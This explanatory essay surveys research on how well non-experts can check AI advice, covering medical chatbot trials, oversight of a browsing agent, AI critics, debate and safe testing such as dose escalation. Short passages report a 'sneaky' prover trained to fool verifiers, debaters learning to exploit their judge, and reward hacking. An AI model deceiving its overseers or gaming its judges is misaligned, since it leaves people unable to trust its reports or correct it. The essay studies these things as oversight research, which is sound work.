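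When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 95 per cent of the time. When members of the public described the same scenarios in conversation, the models did so about 69 per cent of the time. The users' final answers included a relevant condition less than 35 per cent of the time. So in about three in ten cases the model never named a relevant condition, often because the user had left out important symptoms. In about another third, the model named one but the user didn't include it in the final answer. This was partly because users listed fewer conditions than the models had mentioned, but they were also poor at picking the relevant ones.

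The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people using chatbots. Using a chatbot made no clear difference to the choice of care. Participants chose correctly 43 per cent of the time overall, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. When the models were given all the facts and answered alone, they chose the correct care 56 per cent of the time on average, so some of their advice was still wrong.

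Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The second user had no reason to suspect that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite answer. Asking again in a new conversation takes little effort and might have revealed the problem.

Another user seems to have withheld some information and then used it to test the conditions that the model suggested. A condition that doesn't fit the withheld facts is probably wrong, and checking for this requires no medical training. However, withholding those facts for the whole conversation would be risky, since the model may not suggest the right condition without them.

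### Not looking, looking in the wrong place and misreading

Someone overseeing an AI may miss an error because they don't look for it, look in the wrong place, or misread the relevant evidence. All three happened in the studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), a paper mostly from Microsoft Research. The studies concerned an *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, in this case mainly by browsing websites. The agent records its steps, with explanations and screenshots, so that the user can see what it did. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents, so they should have been better at catching errors than most people.

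In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium rather than daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate instead. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer.

Some people saw a warning sign and decided not to look further. One participant realised that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, which seemed to defeat the purpose, but said "I'm just gonna trust it". This is understandable, since there were three tasks running and a long record for each.

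People also fail to check AI advice when checking would take seconds. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either right or wrong answers. The chatbot was GPT-4o, according to a commentary by Shimabukuro (2026).

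Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment with 359 participants, people followed right advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. These rates cover only the times people opened the chat, and those who did may have been the least sure of their own answer. But access to wrong advice also reduced accuracy overall. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* gives average scores of 46 per cent without the chatbot, 71 per cent when it was right and 31 per cent when it was wrong, so many of those who went wrong would have solved the puzzle without it.

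*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports on 77 people who used a chatbot containing plausible false information. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), they answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who accepted more of the false information tended not to read the task properly and tended to copy whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over a false statement but still accepted it. The study compares people's habits, so it can't show that reading the task more carefully would have protected them.

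Other people in the agent studies did check, but they often checked things that had a clear answer, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, and redoing the multiplication would not have revealed it.

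Omissions are especially hard to find in a record of what an agent did. In another task, the agent had to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe website. In most of the failed attempts, it had not scrolled down to the appetiser section, yet every item on the resulting list could still be correct. A participant in a later study pointed out that a user can check whether particular facts are right, but not whether the search was complete.

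People also misread evidence in front of them. One participant believed the agent's record that it had added three items to an online food order, although the basket in the browser showed only two. In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a sensible plan can still go wrong at one step.

The second study also compared three ways to summarise the record. People recognised 39 per cent of wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when they saw a list of the requirements for the result and the agent's assumptions. However, each format was tested on different tasks and only two wrong results, so the difference may have little to do with the format.

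For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around that list and linked each item to the relevant part of the record. The agent ran on GPT-5, and half of its results were wrong. Participants judged 77 per cent of the results correctly with the new interface and 73 per cent with the old one. Going by the published averages, they accepted 11 of 24 wrong results with each interface, so the whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer right results.

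With the new interface, participants who correctly identified a wrong result took an average of 230 seconds, down from 271 with the previous one. But when they missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the previous interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside each requirement may have contributed to this higher confidence, since the ticks were based on the agent's own account and were sometimes wrong.

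These three failures need different remedies. Making a check quicker, or paying people to do it, can help those who wouldn't otherwise look. It does little for someone who doesn't know that Washington residents pay a different price. She needs a list of possible errors from someone who knows the subject. Someone who finds the right page of a surgery textbook but misunderstands it needs training or an expert. Recchia's participants were paid to spend 20 minutes on each question, so they mostly had trouble knowing where to look and how to interpret what they found.

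### Learning from feedback

People might learn to distrust a bad adviser if they used it for long enough. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with GPT-4.5. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, so it was always right for some people and always wrong for others.

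When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they soon learned the difference, accepting advice from the always-right chatbot 67 per cent of the time and from the always-wrong one 21 per cent of the time. Without this feedback, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 per cent. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Without feedback, five conversations with the always-wrong chatbot did not help participants recognise that its advice was wrong.

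The questions were deliberately hard. People in a preliminary test got 47 per cent of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to help them spot the chatbot's mistakes. The homeowner knows just as little about walls, and she gets no such feedback before she has to decide.

Feedback may also be less useful when an AI system is right about some questions and wrong about others, as is more typical. In one experiment, Shaw and Nave gave people feedback and paid them for each correct answer, but wrong advice still reduced accuracy. If the chatbot's errors follow no pattern that people can recognise, learning that it got the last puzzle wrong does little to help them judge its next answer.

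### How far the results apply to newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and the newer ones used GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Developers have replaced all of these models, so the accuracy figures for people using them are out of date. Someone who accepted every answer from a better model would now score higher on the same questions.

The human failures probably carry over better to more accurate models. Users still won't know surgery or contract law, and they will have more reason to assume that the model is right. Questioning the model may even become less effective. In Recchia's first experiment, many of the people who caught an error did so because gpt-3.5-turbo contradicted itself, and they wouldn't have that clue with a model that stayed consistent when it was wrong.

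The more accurate a model is, the fewer of its right answers people can reject if their checking is to improve on its accuracy. In that experiment, participants caught 37.5 per cent of errors and rejected about 18 per cent of right answers. At that catch rate, people improve on a model that is right 75 per cent of the time only if they reject fewer than 12.5 per cent of its right answers. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, the limit falls to just under 2 per cent.

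It is harder to predict how newer models would change the medical results. A newer model might ask about symptoms a patient forgot to mention, which would reduce the first loss that Bean and colleagues found. They expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Their test with simulated patients in place of the participants shows why this is hard to predict. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, far more often than people did, and their results for each scenario didn't predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

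Newer models still give wrong medical advice that people would need to catch. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The best model was right 74 per cent of the time. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on questions about breathing problems, but all three made major safety errors.

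Even the models' own error rates are in dispute. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested ChatGPT Health, a feature OpenAI launched in January 2026. The feature recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of emergencies, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which argues that such figures depend heavily on how the tester asks the questions. In one case, changing only the required answer format moved a model from 0 to 100 per cent correct. None of these tests involved patients, so they can't show how many of the errors a patient would notice.

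## Does help from other AI systems make lay checking reliable?

A homeowner who doesn't know what a wall might do besides hold up a floor could ask another AI system to help her check the advice. It could retrieve evidence for her to read, such as the page of an engineering guide that a claim depends on. It could criticise the advice and name a weak point for her to examine. Or two AI systems could debate the question, each trying to win by exposing the other's mistakes. In each case, she would judge what the AI found instead of having to search for it herself. GPT-4's research suggestions for Recchia's participants had the same purpose, but following them still took a lot of work, and they didn't help.

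### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Most chatbots will explain an answer on request, but an explanation doesn't necessarily make the answer easier to check. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. In their example, an AI system says that there is a way through a maze. A person given only that answer has to solve the maze to check it. If the system also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall without knowing how the system found it. If the path does cross a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the answer may still be right because there may be another way through.

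Many systems instead explain a conclusion by showing which words or features influenced it. A system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might show that age counted heavily. This tells the reader something about how the system works, but doesn't show whether its prediction about this defendant is right.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the AI's explanation let people verify its answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known.

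*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar idea on 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, its highlighted path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers, presumably because following it was much easier than solving a maze that size.

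Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same path but took more effort to follow, and people who got them did no better than people who got no explanation. Paying people 50 cents rather than 1 cent for each maze they solved correctly made them less likely to accept wrong answers.

In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. But the researchers could colour the mistake only because they knew where it was, and an AI system that could mark its own errors this way would hardly need a person to catch them. Also, the explanation of a wrong answer about a real wall may contain no visible error.

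### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested evidence and explanations on a more realistic task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A fact-checking AI could search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim, and give a verdict with a confidence score. Across all 1,918 sentences, its verdicts were right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for the average person working without it.

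The AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower on 280 sentences. It was right on 60.5 per cent of these, while a majority vote of several people was right on 71.3 per cent. Using the people's vote for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3 per cent.

They then tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 difficult sentences, even though it judged them less accurately than people did. Separate groups saw different parts of its output. The table shows how often people were right when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

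| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| The above, with confidence score | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on it too heavily. Of the forms of help tested, this one helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so overall these people did no better than those working alone. Search results and quotations were the only form of help that clearly improved overall accuracy, raising it to 73.3 per cent. When the AI's verdict was wrong, this evidence didn't mislead people, though the small improvement could be chance. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been useful even when the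 AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

When more people saw the evidence and voted on the difficult sentences, accuracy on the whole set rose to 91.3 per cent. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences they scored. But in a later round, people had improved with practice and were right 82.7 per cent of the time without help. Seeing the evidence then made no clear difference, and seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate.

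Evidence helps only people who can interpret it, and Recchia's participants often could not. The homeowner might benefit more from knowing when the AI is unsure, if its confidence scores are roughly accurate, as they were in this study.

### Criticism

An overseer with a good criticism knows where to look. If a critic claims that a program fails when someone enters a negative number, the overseer can enter one to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented some flaws. Jain and colleagues point out that OpenAI's CriticGPT did better than individual people in 2024, but people using it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

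Elasky and colleagues tested criticism with AI models in every role. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and another agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a version in which the first model defended its solution and there was no critic. They scored the judge with a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

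Adding the critic improved the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five combinations of models and made no clear difference in the other two. Where the critic helped, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right solutions as before.

In the two combinations where criticism didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also did less checking of its own. Without a critic, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, verified the solution itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent, and otherwise mostly summarised what the other models had written. A critic meant to make the overseer's checking easier can therefore end up replacing it. Five combinations are too few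 to establish a general rule, and people may behave differently from AI judges.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a user could get most of the help from one independent critique. Replacing the critic with a second model that defended its own solution didn't produce the same benefit on the programming problems.

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to solve math problems in a way that a small model could verify. They rewarded the strong model for correct solutions that the small model accepted when it played a "helpful" role, and for wrong solutions that fooled the small model when it played a "sneaky" role. They then trained the small model to tell the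 two kinds apart. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the method can also make a deceptive model more convincing. Elasky and colleagues note that it trains for clear reasoning rather than true conclusions.

### Debates with a human judge

Debate experiments have had mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters in a similar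 set-up and found that making them more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

In these experiments, debate may have helped partly because the debaters could quote passages the judge hadn't seen. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming, with weaker AI models as judges. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly.

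Two recent trials with human judges are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after they read an AI debate. When a single AI consultant argued for one answer, accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life. They balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate. Among people who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

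The improvement after debate is unlikely to be chance, but 57.6 per cent is not much better than tossing a coin. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people and the consultancy group 80, so chance could explain the nine-point gap between their final scores. However, people's confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. Among all those who read a debate and were at least 85 out of 100 confident, 75 per cent were right, although only about a quarter of judgements were that confident.

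AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Why a bad consultant is easy to beat

In a *consultancy*, one AI system argues for an answer and a person judges it. Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant's side, so it argued for the wrong answer half the time, as in most earlier comparisons. This gives researchers many wrong answers to study and reasonably models an adviser that is trying to deceive. But a judge who always believes such a consultant will be right only half the time, so debate can produce better judgments than consultancy and still not be very useful.

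Worse, consultancy can become an easier baseline to beat as AI improves. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. Debate's advantage over consultancy could therefore grow even if people judged debates no better than before.

In *open consultancy*, the AI system chooses which answer to defend. This baseline is much harder for debate to beat, because a capable system is usually right and a person can do well just by believing it. Open consultancy is also closer to the homeowner's position. If her adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, a debate that made her right 80 per cent of the time would lead to four times as many wrong decisions as trusting the adviser, even though it would easily beat an assigned consultant.

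In Carro and colleagues' study, five commercial models that the researchers considered weaker than the debaters answered about 85 to 93 per cent of the questions correctly before reading any debate. People answered 57.6 per cent correctly after reading the debates. They would probably have done much better by asking one of the weaker models and accepting its answer.

In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, which used open consultancy, people who only chatted with the model scored 69 per cent, and those who first read its arguments for both answers scored 73 per cent. The arguments may have helped a little, but neither group beat the model alone, so people still had no reason to prefer their own judgement to the model's. Elasky and colleagues also let the first model choose its answer, so the gains from criticism in their experiment are more convincing than gains over a consultant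 that was assigned its answer.

### Can persuasive skill overwhelm the truth?

Debate works only if the truth gives a debater some advantage. If a skilled AI system can make either side sound right, the judge may reward skill instead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence of that skill. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere had AI systems and people try to change participants' minds about UK policies. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had researched the issues beforehand. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its replies, it still moved people 4.1 points further than they did.

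The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. In a typical 14-minute conversation, that is one about every 23 seconds, which is faster than anyone can check them. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 claims, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind. Most of the effect wore off within five to ten months, but that is too late for a homeowner who hires a builder next week.

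Nobody argued the other side in these conversations. Supporters of debate can reply that two equally skilled advocates would cancel out each other's persuasive power and leave the judge to decide on the merits. The COVID-19 trial gives this reply some support. Among people who started with mainstream beliefs, accuracy fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent with a single consultant but rose from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent with a debate.

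Opposing arguments can cancel out each other's persuasive effect without helping the person judging them, though. Jain and colleagues also tried showing people two complete fact-checks side by side, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. People no longer relied too heavily on the AI, but they did no better than people without help, even when the AI's own verdict was right. They may have ignored both fact-checks because there was so much to read.

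When AI systems disagree, the correct answer may not prevail. When Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, a copy that was alone in holding the right answer abandoned it 25.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent for a copy that was alone in holding the wrong answer. The researchers had instructed the copies to start with particular beliefs, so this difference may partly reflect how firmly they followed instructions. In panels that mixed different models, those alone with the wrong answer switched more often.

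Training can also teach debaters the judge's weaknesses. Wells and colleagues (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, used debate to train models on mathematical reasoning. Accuracy improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026), however, found that debate training produced less *reward hacking* (earning reward without doing the task properly) than ordinary training with AI feedback.

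### Who checks the helper?

If the homeowner can't judge her adviser, she probably can't judge an AI critic of its advice either, and she would have the same problem with a third system that checked the critic. She can avoid this problem when the critic points her to something she can check herself. If it says that the adviser overlooked a beam at the edge of one photograph, she can look at the photograph and doesn't have to trust the critic. An incompetent critic might waste her time with false objections, but she would find out that they were false.

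When an AI critic finds nothing wrong, a non-expert has nothing to check and must rely on how often the critic notices mistakes. She must also rely on the critic's accuracy when she doesn't understand its objection. Such an objection is still some evidence against the advice if the critic objects to wrong advice more often than to right advice. Goldman's argument puts much the same condition on a second adviser.

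Suppose the homeowner's adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, and the critic objects to 60 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. The critic's figures are assumptions, like the earlier costs. An objection raises the chance that the advice is wrong from 5 to 24 per cent, and silence lowers it to 2.3 per cent. But if she can hire an engineer for £600, she should do so whether or not the critic objects, so the critic doesn't help her. She could justify skipping the engineer when the critic is silent only if it caught about 90 per cent of wrong answers.

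If she can't get an engineer, removing the wall unless the same critic objects yields £6,550 on average, compared with £4,500 for trusting the adviser alone. An unverified helper can therefore be worth using when there is no better check, even if it misses four errors in ten.

She would still need a reason to believe the critic's figures. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing beforehand whether the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge will check its claims. Both tests require cases with known answers and with errors like those the adviser really makes, including any the critic would share. As with an adviser's track record, such cases are much easier to get for walls than for pension reforms. Where nobody can supply the answers in time, the critic can help only by raising objections its readers can check themselves.

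## What can be done when the test itself is dangerous?

If the homeowner can't get an engineer, and no other AI system gives her anything she can check for herself, she could still find out about the wall by starting to take it down. The calculations so far have assumed that a check costs money but does no damage. For a hazardous test, let *H* be the harm the test does when the advice is wrong. Assume for now that the test always gives the right result and does no harm when the advice is right. On average it then yields

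*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* − *c*

If she trusted wrong advice she would lose *L* rather than *H*, but she would save the cost of the test. The test is therefore better than trusting when

(1 − *p*)(*L* − *H*) > *c*

Knocking down the wall to see whether the ceiling holds can never meet this condition, because the test is the full action. *H* equals *L*, so the left side is zero, and if the advice is wrong, she learns this only by suffering the whole loss.

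Suppose instead that a builder supports the ceiling with temporary steel props, takes out the wall, and lowers the props very slightly to see whether the ceiling follows. If it does, the builder raises the props again and rebuilds the wall. Assume that the props cost £1,500 and limit the damage to £5,000. With the earlier figures and *p* at 0.95, her options compare as follows:

| Option | Harm if the advice is wrong | Cost | Average result |
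|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the advice | £100,000 | £0 | £4,500 |
| Knock the wall down and watch | £100,000 | £0 | £4,500 |
| Test with props | £5,000 | £1,500 | £7,750 |
| Ask the engineer | £0 | £600 | £8,900 |

The engineer is still the best choice, and would be at any fee up to £1,750. But if there is no engineer, the props are worth much more than they cost. They also make it reasonable to act on weaker advice. Trusting beats leaving the wall alone only if *p* is above about 0.91, while testing with props does so if *p* is above 0.43. (These sums leave out the builder, who is standing under the ceiling.)

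A real test may also miss the error. Lowering the props shows whether the wall holds up the floor, but not whether it stops the house swaying in a storm. If wrong advice passes the test with probability *b*, the condition becomes

(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)(*L* − *H*) > *c*

If the props miss three errors in ten, the average result falls to £6,325, which is still better than trusting the advice. A test that missed nearly all errors would be useless even if it were perfectly safe. Making a dangerous test smaller or shorter to reduce the risk may also make it miss more errors.

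### The man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old patient who for three months had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online. He went to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital detained him for psychiatric care. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He improved over a three-week stay and was still well, without medication, two weeks later.

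The man had read that salt can be harmful, but he could find only advice about eating less sodium. He decided to cut out chloride instead, in what the report calls a "personal experiment." He consulted ChatGPT, and he told the doctors he had read there that bromide can replace chloride.

The doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody can say whether ChatGPT recommended eating bromide. They think the answer was probably about some other use, such as cleaning. They infer from the dates that the patient used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, both now obsolete. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and said that context matters, but contained no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises newspapers for sensationalising the case, yet states as fact that AI recommended the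 swap. It adds that the man distilled his own water, which would lead a psychiatrist to ask about earlier paranoid tendencies.

Whatever ChatGPT wrote, eating the substance every day was the full action rather than a partial test of the idea, so *H* equalled *L*. For most of the three months, he had no warning that he could interpret.

The taste would not have alerted him. A medical note from 1871, *Bromide of Sodium*, recommends the compound partly because it tastes "very like common salt" and mixes easily with food. Bromide also builds up slowly. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025) gives its half-life in people as about 285 hours, or 12 days. At that rate, someone who takes the same amount every day reaches only a third of the eventual level after a week, and about four-fifths after a month.

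His bromide level probably rose higher and for longer because he had also stopped eating salt to avoid chloride. The kidneys remove bromide faster when the diet contains more chloride. Doctors once used this effect in treating epilepsy and, according to *Salt Starvation in the Bromide Treatment of Epilepsy* (1902), could halve a patient's dose of bromide by restricting table salt.

The symptoms can take as long to appear as his experiment lasted. Hamilton wrote in *Therapeutics of Epilepsy* in 1876 that signs of bromide poisoning took about three months on average to develop in his patients. In one of the rat studies that Bennekou and colleagues review, signs of harm to the nervous system began after about eight weeks. If the man had tried sodium bromide for only one week, he would probably have felt fine and concluded that it was safe. The harm would have been small, but *b* would have been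 close to 1.

As he recovered, he told the doctors that he had recently noticed acne, tiredness, poor sleep, thirst and slight unsteadiness. All of these have much more common causes, and someone who believes he is improving his diet has little reason to connect them with the change.

Bromide can also impair a person's ability to notice its symptoms. In *Bromide of Potassium Pushed to Its Full Extent*, published in 1869, a man with epilepsy describes how a high dose made him muddle his words and spend several evenings on half an hour's accounts. He writes that the weakening of his mind was "less noticeable to me" than his heavy sleep. His wife and his business partner saw the change and knew the cause, and he recovered about a week after stopping. The man in the 2025 report had apparently told nobody who could link his symptoms to bromide, and he came to believe that his neighbour was poisoning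 him.

Even a blood test could have misled him. Standard equipment can register bromide as chloride, and his first result showed far too much chloride, although he had spent three months trying to avoid it. His doctors needed advice from poison specialists to work out what was wrong.

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI pointed to its terms, under which users should not treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. This advice is sound but doesn't specify a suitable check, and the man may well have thought he was carrying one out. A better check would have been to ask a pharmacist whether sodium bromide is safe to eat.

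### How medicine makes a first test smaller

Drug developers can't avoid hazardous tests altogether, but they can greatly reduce *H*. They first test compounds on human cells and on animals, which rules out some dangerous ones before any person is at risk. These tests also help them choose a first dose, usually a small fraction of the amount that did animals no harm. If the first volunteers tolerate it, doctors give a larger dose and wait again, a procedure called *dose escalation*.

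Suppose a drug causes visible reactions above some unknown dose. If each dose is twice the last, the first to cause a reaction will be less than twice that threshold. If each is ten times the last, it could be almost ten times the threshold. Doubling from one sixty-fourth of the intended dose takes seven doses, whereas increasing tenfold from one hundredth takes three, so the safer trial takes longer. Neither limit holds if the first dose is already too high, or if reactions appear only after the next dose.

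Trials also need a stopping rule written before anyone takes the drug. Otherwise, researchers who hope to continue have to decide mid-trial whether a worrying sign counts. Under one rule, long common in cancer trials, three patients receive a dose, and if none has a serious side effect, the next three receive a higher one. If one patient has a serious side effect, three more receive the same dose, and the dose rises only if none of them has one. If two or more of the first three have serious side effects, the dose goes no higher.

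Because the rule relies on so few people, it can err in either direction. If a dose seriously harms half of all patients, the trial has a 17 per cent chance of moving on to a higher dose. If a dose seriously harms only one in ten, the trial has a 9 per cent chance of stopping there.

Doctors can also give each new dose to one volunteer and wait before treating the others. If the dose would harm everybody, one person is hurt instead of, say, six. Waiting helps much less against a reaction that affects one person in ten, because the first volunteer would probably be fine.

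### TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells called T cells. No person had taken it before. All six had a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes of a single dose and became critically ill 12 to 16 hours after the infusion (Suntharalingam and Panoskaltsis, 2006, *Cytokine storm in a phase 1 trial of the anti-CD28 monoclonal antibody*). Nobody died, but some of the men suffered long-term consequences (Royal Statistical Society, 2007).

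The company behind the drug, TeGenero, had carried out the usual earlier tests. According to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*, a government-appointed expert group led by Gordon Duff provisionally concluded that these tests met the formal requirements but had failed to predict a safe human dose. The first dose was supposed to be very small, but the researchers had used data from monkeys to work out what counted as small.

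*Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody research, says that scientists later pointed to differences between the human and monkey versions of the T-cell molecule that the drug attaches to. According to Science Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, the expert group considered this kind of problem an "inherent hazard" because a drug that acts in a way specific to one species will have weaker effects in others. Developers therefore learn less about a drug's safety from healthy monkeys when they design it more precisely for people.

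*TGN1412*, a later account of the trial, says that monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, the signalling molecules involved in the men's reaction, and that this should have prompted more caution. It also criticises the developers for doing too few tests on human cells.

Some tests on human cells would have missed the danger. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) describes laboratory work after the trial in which TGN1412 failed to produce the reaction in blood. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* reports that scientists then fixed the antibody in place before exposing human white blood cells to it, and the cells released large amounts of cytokines. A scientist who had run only the simpler test would have recorded a pass. Already knowing that the drug was dangerous helped scientists design the better test.

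Even with a badly chosen dose, the trial could have injured fewer people. The team gave the drug to all six men without waiting to see how the first reacted. All six reacted within 90 minutes, so waiting two hours after the first man would probably have spared the other five. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* adds that the medical team didn't know what was causing the reaction or how to treat it, and that all six might have died if they hadn't gone to intensive care when they did. Good emergency care therefore also reduces *H*.

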